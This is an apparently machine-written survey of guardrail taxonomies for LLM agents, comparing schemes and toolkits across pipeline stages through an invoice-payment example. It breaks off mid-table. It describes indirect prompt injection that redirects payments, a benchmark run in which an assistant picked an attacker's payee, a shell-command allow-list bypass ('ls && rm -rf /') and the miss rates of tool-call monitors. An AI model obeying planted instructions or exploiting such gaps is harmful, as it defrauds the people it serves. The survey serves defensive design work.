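# Taxonomies of guardrails for LLM systems and how they map onto the stages of an agent pipeline

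## Guardrails and the stages of an agent pipeline

A guardrail is a mechanism outside a language model's weights that inspects what passes through the surrounding system and can allow it, block it, change it or escalate it to a person. It may inspect a user's message, a document, a command the model has proposed, or an answer on its way to the user. Guardrails work at runtime, checking each message or action as it comes. *Towards Responsible Generative AI* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), a reference architecture from the Australian science agency CSIRO, similarly describes guardrails as a layer between the model and the other components.

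Safety training, by contrast, changes the model's weights so that it becomes less likely to produce harmful text or choose a harmful action. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers steer the training. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) acknowledges that such methods lower the risk, but notes that a language model's output is probabilistic, so training cannot guarantee that an agent will never break a given rule. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) argues that training puts no barrier between a robot's decision and its movement, so when the trained behaviour fails, nothing outside the model stops the movement.

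Many guardrails are themselves trained classifiers or language models with their own error rates, so they aren't necessarily reliable. But they add a point in the system where software can stop an action that the model has already chosen.

Usage varies between papers. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) uses "intrinsic" for both safety training and learned classifiers on a model's inputs and outputs, and reserves "external" for limits on what an agent is able to do. Under the definition above, a separate classifier is a guardrail because it leaves the weights of the model it monitors unchanged, while safety training is not because it changes them. The paper's distinction still reflects a real difference, since a classifier can misjudge a request to delete a file, but an agent with no means of deleting files cannot delete one, whatever text it reads.

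### The agent loop

A language model by itself only produces text. An agent is a system in which a language model chooses tool calls, sees their results and continues until a task is done. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), describes the same arrangement as software that prompts a model again and again, acts on the output, and puts the results into the next prompt. That surrounding software is the harness. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, sets out the loop in five steps:

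1. The harness sends the model the request, with a list of the tools it may call.
2. The model returns a tool call: the name of a tool, with values filled in for its arguments.
3. The harness runs the corresponding code.
4. The harness sends the tool's output back to the model, together with what came before.
5. The model returns a final response or more tool calls, in which case steps 3 and 4 repeat.

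At step 2 nothing has happened yet. A tool call is a piece of structured text, and the harness is free to refuse it.

Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSafe*, write a check at this point as a function:

*y*ₜ = *f*(*a*ₜ, *H*ₜ, *u*, *T*)

Here *u* is the user's request, *a*ₜ is the action the model proposes at step *t*, *T* is the set of tool descriptions, and *H*ₜ is the history of earlier actions and the resulting observations. The verdict *y*ₜ is safe, controversial or unsafe. The inputs do not include *o*ₜ, the observation that *a*ₜ will produce, because it doesn't exist yet. A check that waits for *o*ₜ has more information, but it can no longer prevent the action.

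### Why two checkpoints are too few

Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* that the only route for an attack on a simple text chatbot runs from the user's input to the model's output. Two checkpoints cover this route, one on the user's message and one on the model's answer. If the output check catches a bad answer, the system withholds it before it harms anyone.

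When an agent uses tools, the output of every call becomes new model input that the user didn't write. A call can also move money or delete data many rounds before the agent writes any reply. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) warn in *GreyZone*, a benchmark of attacks on working agent applications, that the damage may be visible in tool calls or stored data and not in the final response. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) argues that content filters sit between the model and the user, but a check on actions has to sit between the model and the business system that carries out its proposals.

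If an agent makes *n* tool calls, one at a time, the model receives *n* + 1 inputs (the request and *n* results) and produces *n* + 1 outputs (*n* calls and a reply). A chatbot that makes no tool calls has one input and one output, so a pair of filters can inspect both. An agent that reads a mailbox once and makes three payments has ten inputs and outputs in total, and the same pair of filters would inspect only two of them.

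The history of guardrails follows the same path. Llama Guard, a model that Meta released in 2023, classifies user messages and model responses against a list of safety categories. *DT-Guard* (2026) traces its successors, among them WildGuard, which also detects attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules, and PolyGuard, which covers many languages. All of these moderate content. Lu and colleagues had already named checks on retrieved data and tool use in 2024, and the LlamaFirewall toolkit later added an inspection of the agent's reasoning. In *ToolSafe* the guardrail model judges each tool call before it runs. By August 2026 this kind of check had become a default setting in a mass product: Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that a classifier would review the coding agent's tool calls in place of a user clicking "approve". In a study with 1,053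 paid testers, the classifier blocked 89% of planted dangerous commands and the testers caught 13.6%. (The testers were not working on their own code, which may have made them less careful than its owners would be.)

### The accounts-payable example

A finance manager tells an agent to pay this week's emailed invoices under £2,000. The agent can read the mailbox and call a tool, `pay(payee, account, amount)`. It reads the email, plans the payments, calls `pay` once for each invoice and reports back.

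One email looks like a £1,840 invoice from a regular supplier, but it also contains an instruction to replace the supplier's account number with an attacker's. If the agent complies, the resulting call will have the right payee and the right amount, well below the limit, but the wrong account. The manager's intent consists of what she asked for and the company's policies on how to do it. The call falls outside that intent because she authorised payments to suppliers, and nobody authorised a stranger to redirect them.

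This attack is an indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in content that the agent reads while doing a legitimate task. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term and listed email among the delivery routes. The attacker needs no access to the agent, only a way to put text where the agent will find it. NIST traces the weakness to these models combining data and instructions in a single channel. The manager's sentence and the attacker's sentence both reach the model as text, and the model has to infer the difference in authority between them.

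Kim and colleagues distinguish this from malicious data injection, in which the planted material contains a false value but no instruction. If the email instead listed the attacker's account number in the box for bank details, a scanner that looks for hidden commands would find nothing, and the money would still go to the attacker. Anyone who claims that a guardrail handles this example should say which version it handles.

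This fraud is older than agents. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) calls it an invoice or mandate scam, in which the victim tries to pay a legitimate payee and a criminal redirects the payment. British victims lost £41.3 million this way in 2025, across 2,305 cases, and 68% of the losses fell on business accounts. Businesses regularly make large genuine payments, so a fraudulent one is harder to spot.

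Zhou and colleagues tested a case very similar to the example on Banking Assistant, an open-source application in which several agents handle accounts and payments. An automated attack tool wrote a note on an invoice registered to a vendor called Contoso. The test harness then asked the assistant to retrieve the invoice and help pay it. In one run, the assistant chose "Alice", the attacker's recipient, as the payee and selected a payment method. The run ended when the assistant asked the user to confirm, and no money moved. The benchmark's four attack tools each had three runs in this scenario, and none achieved a completed payment.

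The confirmation step offers some protection, but less than it seems to, because it was only an instruction in the system prompt, the application's standing instructions to the model. It therefore depended on the same model that had just accepted the wrong payee. The note in that run contained no instruction to skip it. Code in the harness that held every payment until a user approved it would be a guardrail in the strict sense, since no note on an invoice could switch it off. The user would still have to notice the error, and one wrong account number under a familiar supplier's name is much harder to spot than "Alice" in place of "Contoso".

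### Seven stages

The loop and the example together give seven pipeline stages. A guardrail's options at each stage depend on the data available and on how much has already happened.

| Stage | What exists at that point | What is still reversible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Request | The manager's instruction, her identity, the company's payment policies | Everything |
| Retrieved content | The week's emails, with the planted instruction among them | Everything outside the agent; the harness can remove or flag an email before the model reads it |
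| Reasoning and plan | The model's list of invoices and intended payments, if the harness can read it | Everything outside the agent; the harness can discard the plan |
| Proposed tool call | `pay` with an exact payee, account and amount | This payment, by refusing the call; earlier payments have gone |
| Execution | The transfer in progress at the bank | Whatever the bank can cancel or recall |
| Returned result | A receipt or an error message, with any text attached to it | Later payments, and the entry of hostile text into the next round; for this payment, only a recall |
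| Final reply | The agent's report to the manager | The wording of the report |

Retrieved content and returned results overlap, because an agent usually fetches its email through a tool call, and the same scanner can inspect both. The stages differ in whether the agent has already changed something outside itself. Fetching an email changes nothing, but by the time a payment receipt arrives, the agent has already sent the money.

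Actuation, the moment an action changes something outside the agent, happens at execution, and how reversible it is depends on the tool. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that file edits inside a project folder skip the classifier, partly because the user can review them through version control. Bank transfers have no such record to roll back. Victims of invoice and mandate scams got back 48% of their losses in 2025, according to UK Finance, so on average perhaps half of a payment can be recovered, and only after somebody notices the problem. For payments, the proposed tool call is therefore the last stage at which a guardrail can refuse the action before it affects anything outside the agent. Checking the plan happens earlier but is less conclusive, because the model may list the correct account in its plan and put a different one in the call.

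No single stage contains all the information needed to check the £1,840 payment. The £2,000 limit is in the request, the planted instruction is in the email, and the arguments are in the call. The supplier's genuine account number may be in none of these. It is in the company's records from before the email arrived, and a guardrail has to fetch it from there to compare it with the call's arguments.

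Claude Code's auto mode shows how designers choose among these data. A scanner checks returned results and adds a warning when a tool's output looks like an attempt to hijack the agent. A separate classifier checks proposed tool calls, and it receives only the user's messages and the calls themselves. Anthropic removes tool outputs and the model's own prose so that neither planted text nor the model's justifications can sway the verdict. As a result, the classifier cannot tell where a value in a call came from. In the invoice example, such a classifier would receive the manager's instruction and a plausible payment to a supplier, with no sign that the account number came from the suspicious email. The scanner or a lookup in the supplier records would have to catch the problem.

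### False alarms and misses

A guardrail produces a false positive, or false alarm, when it blocks or flags something harmless, such as a payment to a supplier that really has changed banks. It produces a false negative, or miss, when it lets something harmful through, such as the payment to the attacker. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the guardrail blocks or flags, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful cases that it lets through.

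Making a guardrail more cautious usually means that it misses fewer dangerous actions but blocks more harmless ones. Auto mode's classifier works in two passes. The first is a quick filter, instructed to lean towards blocking, which stops 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of cases where the agent exceeded what the user had authorised. A slower second pass re-examines whatever the filter flagged. This reduces false alarms to 0.4% but raises the miss rate to 17%, a figure based on only 52 cases. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to.

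A single accuracy figure can hide how often a guardrail misses unsafe calls and how often it flags safe ones. Mou and colleagues tested several models as guardrails on 1,220 tool calls from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. Of these calls, 868 were safe. GPT-4o, an older general-purpose model, missed none of the unsafe calls, but its accuracy of 55.7% implies that it flagged about 62% of the safe ones. Qwen3Guard, a model built for moderating content, missed 98% of the unsafe calls and flagged roughly 1.5% of the safe ones. Its accuracy was 70.6%, higher than GPT-4o's but slightly below the 71.1% that approving every call would have scored.

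The consequences of an error also depend on the stage. When auto mode refuses a tool call, the agent receives the reason and can try another way, so a false alarm there mostly leads to a retry. After three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, the system escalates to the user. A false alarm on retrieved content can be harder to notice. If the harness drops a genuine invoice before the model reads it, the supplier goes unpaid, and the agent's report to the manager is unlikely to mention it.

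## Taxonomies that sort guardrails by what they inspect

Anyone placing guardrails on an agent needs a list of what a guardrail could inspect, if only to notice what they have left out. *Swiss Cheese Model for AI Safety* (Shamsujjoha, Lu and colleagues, 2024) provides an unusually detailed one. The team works at CSIRO's Data61, and two of its members, Lu and Zhu, also worked on CSIRO's earlier reference architecture for agents.

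The taxonomy comes from a literature review that analyzed 32 studies. The team ran its search in March 2024, scored each study from 1 to 5 on five criteria, such as relevance to agents and clarity of method, and excluded any that averaged below 2. They later reinstated some of these because they were close to the main studies. According to the review, existing guardrails mostly protect a single object, such as the prompt or the model's output, which is probably why the taxonomy has little on tool calls.

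### Fourteen qualities and thirteen actions

One half of the taxonomy lists 14 quality attributes. Accuracy, efficiency, privacy, security, safety, fairness and compliance are properties of the agent that a guardrail can protect. Generalisability, customisability, adaptability, traceability, portability, interoperability and interpretability mostly describe the guardrail itself. Shamsujjoha and colleagues merged the two groups on purpose, because some attributes, such as security, matter both to developers and to the people who rely on the agent. Separating the groups helps when deciding where to place guardrails, because a designer has to decide which guardrail protects privacy in the prompts, but the same question makes no sense for portability.

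The list has no entry for the guardrail's own error rate. "Accuracy" concerns false statements by the agent, and "efficiency" concerns slow responses and endless loops. Generalisability is the closest, since it requires a guardrail to work reliably across varied situations. So a team could go through all 14 entries without asking how many harmful payments its guardrail misses, or how many genuine ones it holds up.

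The other half covers design options, and the most useful of these is a set of 13 actions. A guardrail can block an item, filter something out of it, modify it, flag it or call for human intervention. It can validate an artefact against preset criteria or evaluate a result. It can also retry a request, fall back to an earlier step, defer the task until more information arrives, or isolate a suspect user or component. The last two actions are parallel calls (sending the same request several times and picking the best response) and redundancy (keeping a backup, such as a second sensor). These look like ordinary reliability engineering, because they make failures less likely but don't determine whether an action may go ahead. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) uses a shorter list, in which a guardrail allows, denies, delays, escalates or reshapes an action.

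The remaining options concern how a guardrail applies rules and who sets them. Rules may be uniform, ranked by priority or dependent on context, and either hard (non-negotiable) or soft. They may come from an industry regulator, an organisation, a development team or an individual user. The guardrail may handle one type of data or several, and it may use fixed rules, machine learning or both. In the accounts-payable example, the £2,000 limit could be a hard rule, set by the organisation and enforced by a one-line comparison. Deciding whether an email looks suspicious is a softer judgement that would probably require a trained model.

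### Which actions go with which targets

Shamsujjoha and colleagues then list 13 targets that the actions can apply to. Three are pipeline targets: prompts, intermediate results and final results. The other ten are artefacts, meaning the parts and products of an agent: goals, context, memory, reasoning, plans, workflows, tools, knowledge bases, other agents and foundation models (large general-purpose models, including language models). In a table that pairs these targets with the 13 actions, they mark 92 of the 169 combinations as suitable.

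The paper doesn't explain these pairings, but the reasons for most of them are easy to infer. Filtering applies to prompts, final results, context, memory, knowledge bases and models, which all hold or produce content, so a guardrail can remove one part and keep the rest. Isolation applies to memory, knowledge bases, other agents and models, all of which an attacker might have poisoned or compromised. Falling back applies mostly to steps and components that can fail, such as plans, workflows, tools and other agents. Models have the most available actions, with eleven, and intermediate results have the fewest, with three.

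The table lists "validate" but not "evaluate" for goals, reasoning and plans, and "evaluate" but not "validate" for prompts, intermediate results, final results, context, memory, tools, knowledge bases, other agents and models. Workflows get both. Under the paper's definitions, this means guardrails check the agent's intentions against criteria in advance and assess most other targets by their results. Assessing results is reasonable for a knowledge base, but a tool that moves money needs to be checked before it runs.

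### What the table leaves out

Intermediate results are the outputs an agent produces on the way to its final answer. According to the table, a guardrail can flag them, evaluate them or bring in a person, but it cannot block them, modify them or ask for a retry. Yet elsewhere the paper recommends guardrails at every step of the workflow, to catch errors before they reach the final result. If an agent preparing a payment extracts an account number from an email, a guardrail may notice that the number differs from last month's. Under the table's rules it cannot stop the run automatically, so the payment goes out unless a person reacts in time.

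Later designs intervene in the middle of a run. *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (2025) describes guards for agents that research a topic and write it up, placed at the input, planning, research and output stages. Each guard classifies the content at its stage and rates any problem's severity from 1 to 3. The system refuses if the severity is 3. If it is 1 or 2, the system redacts or repairs the offending part and then continues.

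The row for tools has a more serious gap, because it omits both "validate" and "modify". It lists block, parallel calls, retry, fall back, human intervention, defer and evaluate. The accompanying text is mostly about the tool itself, and recommends access controls, restrictions on what a tool can do and vulnerability checks so that the agent invokes only approved and safe tools. In the invoice example, `pay` is approved and safe, but the attack is in the `account` argument. A guardrail that validated the call would compare that argument with the supplier records, and one that modified the call could replace it with the number on file.

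The taxonomy doesn't rule out a check on arguments, but it has no obvious place for one. In the table, plans can be validated and modified, and workflows can be validated. But a sound plan doesn't guarantee a matching tool call, and the text on workflows is about handling exceptions, for instance by forcing a step to fail or retrying a tool call. On a generous reading, restricting a tool's capabilities could include restricting which accounts `pay` accepts.

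The paper's text still suggests that such checks were intended. In its example of flagging, an unusual transaction requested by an agent is held for human review. The requested transaction is a proposed tool call, but "flag" isn't among the actions for tools either. Similarly, the text names execution time as a target, with cut-offs for operations that run too long, but the table has no row for it.

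Two systems from 2026 separate checks that the tools row groups together. In *MAS-Guard* (2026), a guardrail system for single agents and groups of agents, the local guardrail intercepts tool registrations, tool invocations and tool results as separate events. Registration makes a tool available to the agent, and the CSIRO advice about approved tools applies roughly at this point. One component checks tool results for planted instructions. Another checks whether the user's intent and the context support an action that does more than read data. In the invoice example, the first component might catch the instruction in the email, and the second would have to judge the payment. A designer whose checklist listed only "tools" could install just one of these components and mark the item complete.

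*GuardianAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of agent failures that also includes some guardrails, applies them to the proposed call. Each guardrail receives the current plan, the call and its arguments, then passes the call, blocks it or sends corrective feedback so that the agent can try again. If the agent uses up its retries, the guardrail blocks the call permanently and alerts a person, attaching the full history. The feedback serves much the same purpose as "modify", except that the agent writes the correction itself.

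Shamsujjoha and colleagues warn against reading the table too strictly. They derived the pairings partly from the studies and partly from their own analysis, and they call them illustrative rather than exhaustive. An empty cell means only that they did not list a use for that action. A team that treats the table as a checklist may cover several of the seven options for tools without ever asking who checks the arguments. The rows also don't specify what a guardrail requires of its input or guarantees about its output, so they can't be linked into a chain of guarantees.

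### The Swiss cheese architecture

The paper's title refers to an analogy from risk management in which each protective layer is a slice of cheese with holes, and an accident happens only when the holes line up. Shamsujjoha and colleagues use the analogy to turn their taxonomy into a reference architecture, a template that engineers can use to design particular systems.

The template has four parts. The external environment contains users, other agents, tools and knowledge bases. The agent contains a context engine that enriches the user's prompt, a component for reasoning and planning, a component that executes the workflow, and a memory. The guardrails sit around and inside the agent. The fourth part, an infrastructure called AgentOps, records what happened, including which guardrails ran, which version of the model was in use and when. After a misdirected payment, an investigator could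 use these records to see whether any check on the payee had run. The records can also feed back into the guardrails and switch on the relevant ones.

Each slice combines up to three things: a quality to protect, a pipeline stage and an artefact. A slice might cover privacy in prompts, for example, or security in tools. Slices improve on a flat list by showing why "we have a guardrail on prompts" is an incomplete description. Such a guardrail may remove personal data but do nothing about hostile instructions.

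It also creates a very large number of possible slices. Seven protectable qualities and 13 targets give 91 pairs, and the architecture offers no order in which to build them. A small company with an invoice agent can't build 91 guardrails and shouldn't try. To see that a check on the payee's account matters more than, say, a fairness check on the agent's memory, the company has to look at what the agent can do and how much harm a mistake would do.

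Validating the architecture in operation was beyond the scope of the paper, and its authors planned to build guardrail services for a scientific agent platform as a next step. The claim that one layer often covers gaps in another is therefore a design hope, and whether real guardrails share the same gaps is an empirical question. Kim and colleagues also warn of a kind of failure that the Swiss cheese model cannot show, in which one layer weakens another. For example, a sanitiser that strips text out of the data may remove safety instructions that a later guardrail relies on.

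### Guardrails on connections

CSIRO's earlier reference architecture, which Lu and colleagues first circulated in 2023, has a much simpler scheme with five types of guardrail:

- Input guardrails refuse or modify what users send, for instance by removing personal data.
- Retrieval guardrails do the same for data that the agent fetches.
- Execution guardrails apply to the inputs and outputs of tools and of specialised AI models, and can use lists of permitted and prohibited actions.
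- Intermediate guardrails decide at each step whether to carry out an action, whether to call the model at all, or whether to use a prepared response.
- Output guardrails modify or withhold what the model produces.

Checks on a call's arguments and a way to stop a run partway through are both missing from the later table but present here. Checking a tool's inputs covers the first, and a guardrail that decides whether to carry out an action can do the second.

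The most likely explanation is that the two schemes describe different things. Most of the 2023 types describe what passes from the user to the model, from a database to the model, or from the model to a tool. The later artefacts are mostly components and their contents. A tool call is a message from one component to another, so in a list of components it falls somewhere between plans, workflows and tools. The later scheme does have separate places for memory, goals and other agents, which the five earlier types lack. A designer working from the earlier types could easily forget that an instruction planted in an agent's memory may stay there for weeks before the agent reads it. But the older scheme is the better starting point for an agent whose main danger is a bad action.

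Lu and colleagues checked their architecture by mapping its components onto two existing agents, MetaGPT and HuggingGPT. This tests whether the architecture fits real systems, but not whether guardrails placed where the architecture puts them would catch anything.

*Agent Design Pattern Catalogue*, by another CSIRO team (Liu, Lo and colleagues, 2024), takes the idea of traffic further. It describes 18 reusable designs for agents, including "multimodal guardrails", which form a single layer around the foundation model. Everything that users, memory stores and other components send to the model must pass through this layer, as must everything the model sends back. Designers can split the layer into specialised guardrails for user input, data retrieval or calls to outside services. The drawbacks listed in the catalogue include the computing power needed to process several types of data in real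 time and the difficulty of explaining the guardrails' outputs.

Passing every message to and from the model through one layer is attractive because nobody has to remember each artefact separately, and a new tool gets some inspection from the day it arrives. But the layer doesn't inspect data that passes between other parts of the agent. For example, AutoGPT, an open-source agent, had a flaw: when it fetched a web page, it also passed the page's content straight to the user's terminal. Kim and colleagues describe how an attacker could put control codes in the page, which the terminal would interpret as commands to move the cursor or clear the screen. Without hijacking the model, these codes could hide executed commands from the user or trick the user into approving a malicious action. A layer around the model would inspect the copy of the page that goes to the model, but not the copy that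 goes to the terminal.

### Inputs and outputs

Kim and colleagues survey 128 papers from 2023 to October 2025 and divide defences for agents into twelve mechanisms, including two kinds of guardrails. Input guardrails check what comes into the agent from the user, tool results or memory. Output guardrails check what goes out, including replies to users and tool invocations.

A tool call is text that the model has written, so it makes sense to classify it as the model's "output". This also gives the call a definite place, which the CSIRO table does not. The drawback is that very different things share a label. "Output" covers both a chat reply and a bank transfer, and "input" covers both the finance manager's request and a stranger's email.

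The survey partly makes up for this by drawing finer distinctions within each kind. For input guardrails, the most useful distinction is between checking content and checking the source. A content check looks for malicious text, so it misses the invoice fraud when the email contains no instruction. A source check tests whether the data comes from somewhere trustworthy, for instance by comparing a web address with a list of permitted ones. It could catch an invoice from an unknown sender, but it would fail if the attacker had broken into the supplier's mailbox. For output guardrails, the survey separates detecting harmful text from detecting unsafe code and unsafe tool use, and adds checks on whether an action still matches what the user wanted.

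The survey lists several other guardrails under different names. One is information flow control, which labels data by origin or sensitivity and blocks flows that break a policy. Another is human approval, which an output guardrail often triggers. A reader who counts only the two mechanisms with "guardrail" in their names will underestimate how well some agents are protected.

The same label can also make agents look more alike than they are. Kim and colleagues examined six open-source agents, three for coding and three for browsing the web, and all six had at least a partial output guardrail. In Gemini CLI, a coding agent, it restricts file access to the workspace and checks shell commands against lists of allowed and denied ones. OpenHands, another coding agent, has the language model score the risk of each of its own tool calls and requires the user's consent for high-risk ones. The web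 agents block navigation to sensitive addresses, such as the browser's settings pages. A table that only marks whether each agent has an output guardrail would leave out these differences, including OpenHands's reliance on the model to judge its own risk. Comparing input guardrails does reveal a difference, since only the web agents have them. This is presumably because coding agents mostly work in folders that the user already trusts.

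AutoGPT is again the clearest example of a label that hides a problem. It checked shell commands against a list of permitted ones, but it checked only the first word of each line. The line `ls && rm -rf /` therefore passed, because it starts with a harmless command that lists files, even though it then runs one that deletes everything. Kim and colleagues record the list as an output guardrail, and then name output guardrails among the defences that AutoGPT still lacks. Both entries are correct, because the guardrail inspects the right object at the right moment but reads only the first word. Any taxonomy that sorts by object will miss this kind of flaw, since "inspects shell commands" describes a check of one word as well as it describes a full parse.

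The division into inputs and outputs comes from work on chatbots, and three recent schemes still describe only chatbots, with no stage for tools. *SoK* (2025), which systematises research on guardrails against jailbreaks (prompts that try to get a model to break its safety rules), has three stages. Pre-processing guardrails inspect the user's prompt, intra-processing guardrails read signals inside the model while it works, and post-processing guardrails inspect the response. *HE-Guardrail* (2026), which covers models that work with encrypted data, uses the same three stages. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) covers defences in general and has six stages: training, input guard, input modification, inference, output refinement and output guard.

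Unlike the agent taxonomies, these schemes have a separate category for signals inside the model, such as its hidden representations. In the CSIRO table, these would fall under "foundation models" with everything else about the model. A designer can easily extend the chatbot scheme to an agent by applying it to each model call instead of the whole conversation. The prompt is then everything the model reads in that call, and the response is either a tool call or a reply. The result is very close to the scheme of Kim and colleagues.

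The invoice example makes the differences easier to compare. Going by each scheme's definitions, the email, the proposed payment and the receipt would end up in these places:

| Scheme | Email with a planted instruction | Proposed `pay` call | Payment receipt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lu and colleagues | Retrieval or execution guardrail | Execution or intermediate guardrail | Execution guardrail |
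| Shamsujjoha and colleagues | Context or knowledge base | Plans, workflows or tools | Intermediate result |
| Liu and colleagues | Message to the model | Message from the model | Message to the model |
| Kim and colleagues | Input | Output | Input |
| *MAS-Guard* | Tool result | Tool invocation | Tool result |
| *SoK* | No place | No place | No place |

Three of the schemes put the email and the receipt in the same category. Both are text that a tool has returned, but the email comes before the payment and the receipt comes after it. The schemes that do separate them sort by the kind of data, and also have no category for whether the agent has already acted.

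### Grouping by strategy and by time

Some surveys do account for the order of an agent's steps. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviews 274 papers on attacks, defences and security uses of agents. It describes an agent as a loop of eight stages: perception, retrieval, reasoning, planning, action selection, execution, observation and reflection. This division is finer than most of the schemes above, and it separates choosing an action from carrying it out.

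Their main grouping of defences has four parts. Secure-by-design work builds isolation into the architecture, and multi-agent security protects the coordination between agents. Runtime protection contains most of what other authors call guardrails. Security operations covers formal verification, forensics and incident response. A second grouping sorts 92 papers by strategy, and a paper can have several. Monitoring by a language model is the most common, in 53.3% of the papers, followed by limiting what the agent can do at 32.6% and cleaning and filtering inputs at 31.5%. Simulated attacks, at 21.7%, help developers find weaknesses before release but don't stop anything at runtime.

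Sorting by strategy shows that about half of these papers use a language model to monitor a language model. According to the survey, such monitors are slow, costly and open to manipulation themselves. Sorting this way can't show where in the pipeline a monitor runs, so a model that reads incoming emails falls into the same category as one that reviews outgoing payments.

Shahriar and colleagues classify each paper's main defence by where it acts, placing 78.3% before "computation" and 21.7% after it. Computation here means the model's reasoning. A defence comes before computation if it keeps malicious content from influencing the agent, and after if it works once that content is already in. The survey's examples of the second kind include auditing tool calls, so a guardrail that refuses a fraudulent payment before any money moves would count as "after". The 21.7% is therefore not the share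 of defences that act too late, because it includes guardrails that stop harmful actions in time, which are the ones that matter most here.

The survey doesn't use its own eight stages for this count of defences, though it does use them for attacks. Of 78 attack papers, 54 describe a failure in reasoning, 41 a failure in action selection, 9 a failure in execution and none a failure in reflection (a paper can describe more than one). With the same breakdown for defences, a designer could see at which stages attacks are common and guardrails rare. With only "before" and "after", a check on the plan and a check on the resulting tool call are counted in the same category.

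*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) more usefully classifies the 38 studies it reviews by when each study's method checks the agent's plan: before, during or after execution. It also classifies them by formal grounding and by function. Specification turns a requirement into a formal property, verification determines whether the plan satisfies it, and enforcement intervenes if it doesn't.

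The object-based schemes largely assume that someone has already specified what a guardrail should enforce. Shamsujjoha and colleagues, for example, describe validating a plan against predefined criteria, which someone must first write. For the invoice agent, someone has to decide that a supplier's account number must match the company's records, and what should happen when a supplier really has changed banks. Dantas and colleagues regard specification as the bottleneck of the whole field.

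Their scheme also has gaps. It places Constitutional AI, a method of training models on written principles, under both specification and enforcement, so "enforcement" doesn't always mean a mechanism that can stop something at runtime. And because it sorts guardrails by their job and when they act, it doesn't record what they inspect. A runtime rule about the order of steps in a plan and a runtime rule about the account number in a payment could carry the same labels. To find out whether anything checks that account number, a designer still has to ask separately what the guardrail reads and how much of it.

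## The checkpoints that deployed toolkits offer

Toolkit documentation is often more exact than the surveys about what a guardrail reads, because the software has to pass each check a definite input, such as a message, a set of arguments or a session's history. Four libraries, from NVIDIA, Meta, OpenAI and Mozilla.ai, and two cloud services, from Microsoft and Amazon, show how much the options vary. These products change quickly, so the details below are as of early December 2026, when NVIDIA's library was at version 0.24.1 and Meta's was at 1.0.3.

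### What each check receives

NVIDIA calls a check in its NeMo Guardrails library a "rail", and its *Guardrail Types* lists five. Input rails check the user's message before it reaches the model. Retrieval rails filter documents from a knowledge base, dialog rails keep a conversation to a prescribed flow, and output rails check the model's answer. Execution rails run before and after an action, and receive its arguments and result. NVIDIA recommends only execution rails for "agentic security", but notes that input and output rails are the most common.

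These five types belong to the library's default engine, LLMRails. A newer, experimental engine, IORails, has no dialog rails, retrieval rails or custom actions, but it adds two checks on tool traffic, which NVIDIA's *Tool Calling* describes. The first blocks a proposed call unless the developer has declared the tool and the arguments fit its JSON Schema, a machine-readable description of what the tool accepts. The second confirms that each tool result answers an earlier call before the result goes back to the model, but doesn't scan the text for anything harmful.

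Meta's LlamaFirewall is a set of scanners that developers attach to types of message, such as user or assistant messages. According to Meta's *LlamaFirewall Architecture*, PromptGuard 2 is a small classifier that looks for prompt injection in user input and in untrusted content such as web pages. AlignmentCheck audits the agent's reasoning for signs that it has departed from the user's intent. CodeShield analyses code written by the model, and a further layer applies text patterns or short custom prompts. In Meta's *How to use LlamaFirewall*, `scan` takes a single message and `scan_replay` takes the whole trace of a session. The scanner returns "allow" or "block" to the application, which has to act on the result.

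The OpenAI Agents SDK has guardrails for agents and for individual tools. OpenAI's *Guardrails* describes an input guardrail, which receives the same input as the agent, and an output guardrail, which receives the agent's final output. Either can trigger a "tripwire", an error that halts the run. An input guardrail on a tool receives the call and its arguments before the tool runs. It can allow the call, skip it and send the model a message instead, or halt the run. An output guardrail on a tool can inspect the tool's output and replace it. Developers can also mark a tool as needing approval, which pauses the run before the call. The application can save the paused run and resume it once someone has approved or rejected the call, according to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*.

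Microsoft Foundry, a cloud service for building agents, scans at four points: user input, tool call, tool response and output. Microsoft still labels both tool checkpoints as previews. Classifiers receive the proposed call and its arguments at the tool call checkpoint, and everything the tool returned at the tool response checkpoint. Developers choose which risks to scan for at each point, such as hate, personal information or indirect attacks. Microsoft notes that if a scan blocks a tool call, the agent stops until the user writes again. A false alarm is therefore more disruptive than in OpenAI's SDK, where a tool guardrail can reject one call and let the agent continue.

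Microsoft also has a more detailed scheme, the Agent Control Specification, with eight interception points. They are the start and end of a session, the user's input, the final output, and the points before and after every model call and every tool call, as listed by agentgateway (2026), a project that builds a network gateway for agents. The check before a model call receives the tool definitions as well as the messages, so it could catch an attack hidden in a tool's description. None of Foundry's four points obviously covers such an attack. The gateway covers the four points around model and tool calls, and other software has to cover the rest.

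Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, by contrast, works only at the model boundary, checking the prompt before each model call and the response after it. An administrator can make these checks mandatory across a company's account. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, describes tool calls and data from external sources as outside that boundary by design. But an email that a tool returns becomes part of the next prompt, where the guardrail might scan it. If developers tag only parts of a prompt for checking, the tags must include tool results for the guardrail to scan them.

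Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail gives developers a common interface to many existing guardrails. Its *Taxonomy* classifies them by what they detect, where they run, the form of their verdict and how they execute, for example on a local model or a hosted service. It has nine detection categories, including "tool use", which concerns the validity of an agent's actions. But it lists only three places where a guardrail can run: `input`, `output` and `rag_context`, the last for guardrails that read retrieved documents. A developer can find a guardrail for tool calls in the catalogue, but has to work out separately where to put it.

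The table shows each toolkit's dedicated checkpoints at the seven stages. A dash means that it has none.

| Stage | NeMo Guardrails | LlamaFirewall | OpenAI Agents SDK | Microsoft Foundry | Bedrock Guardrails | any-guardrail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
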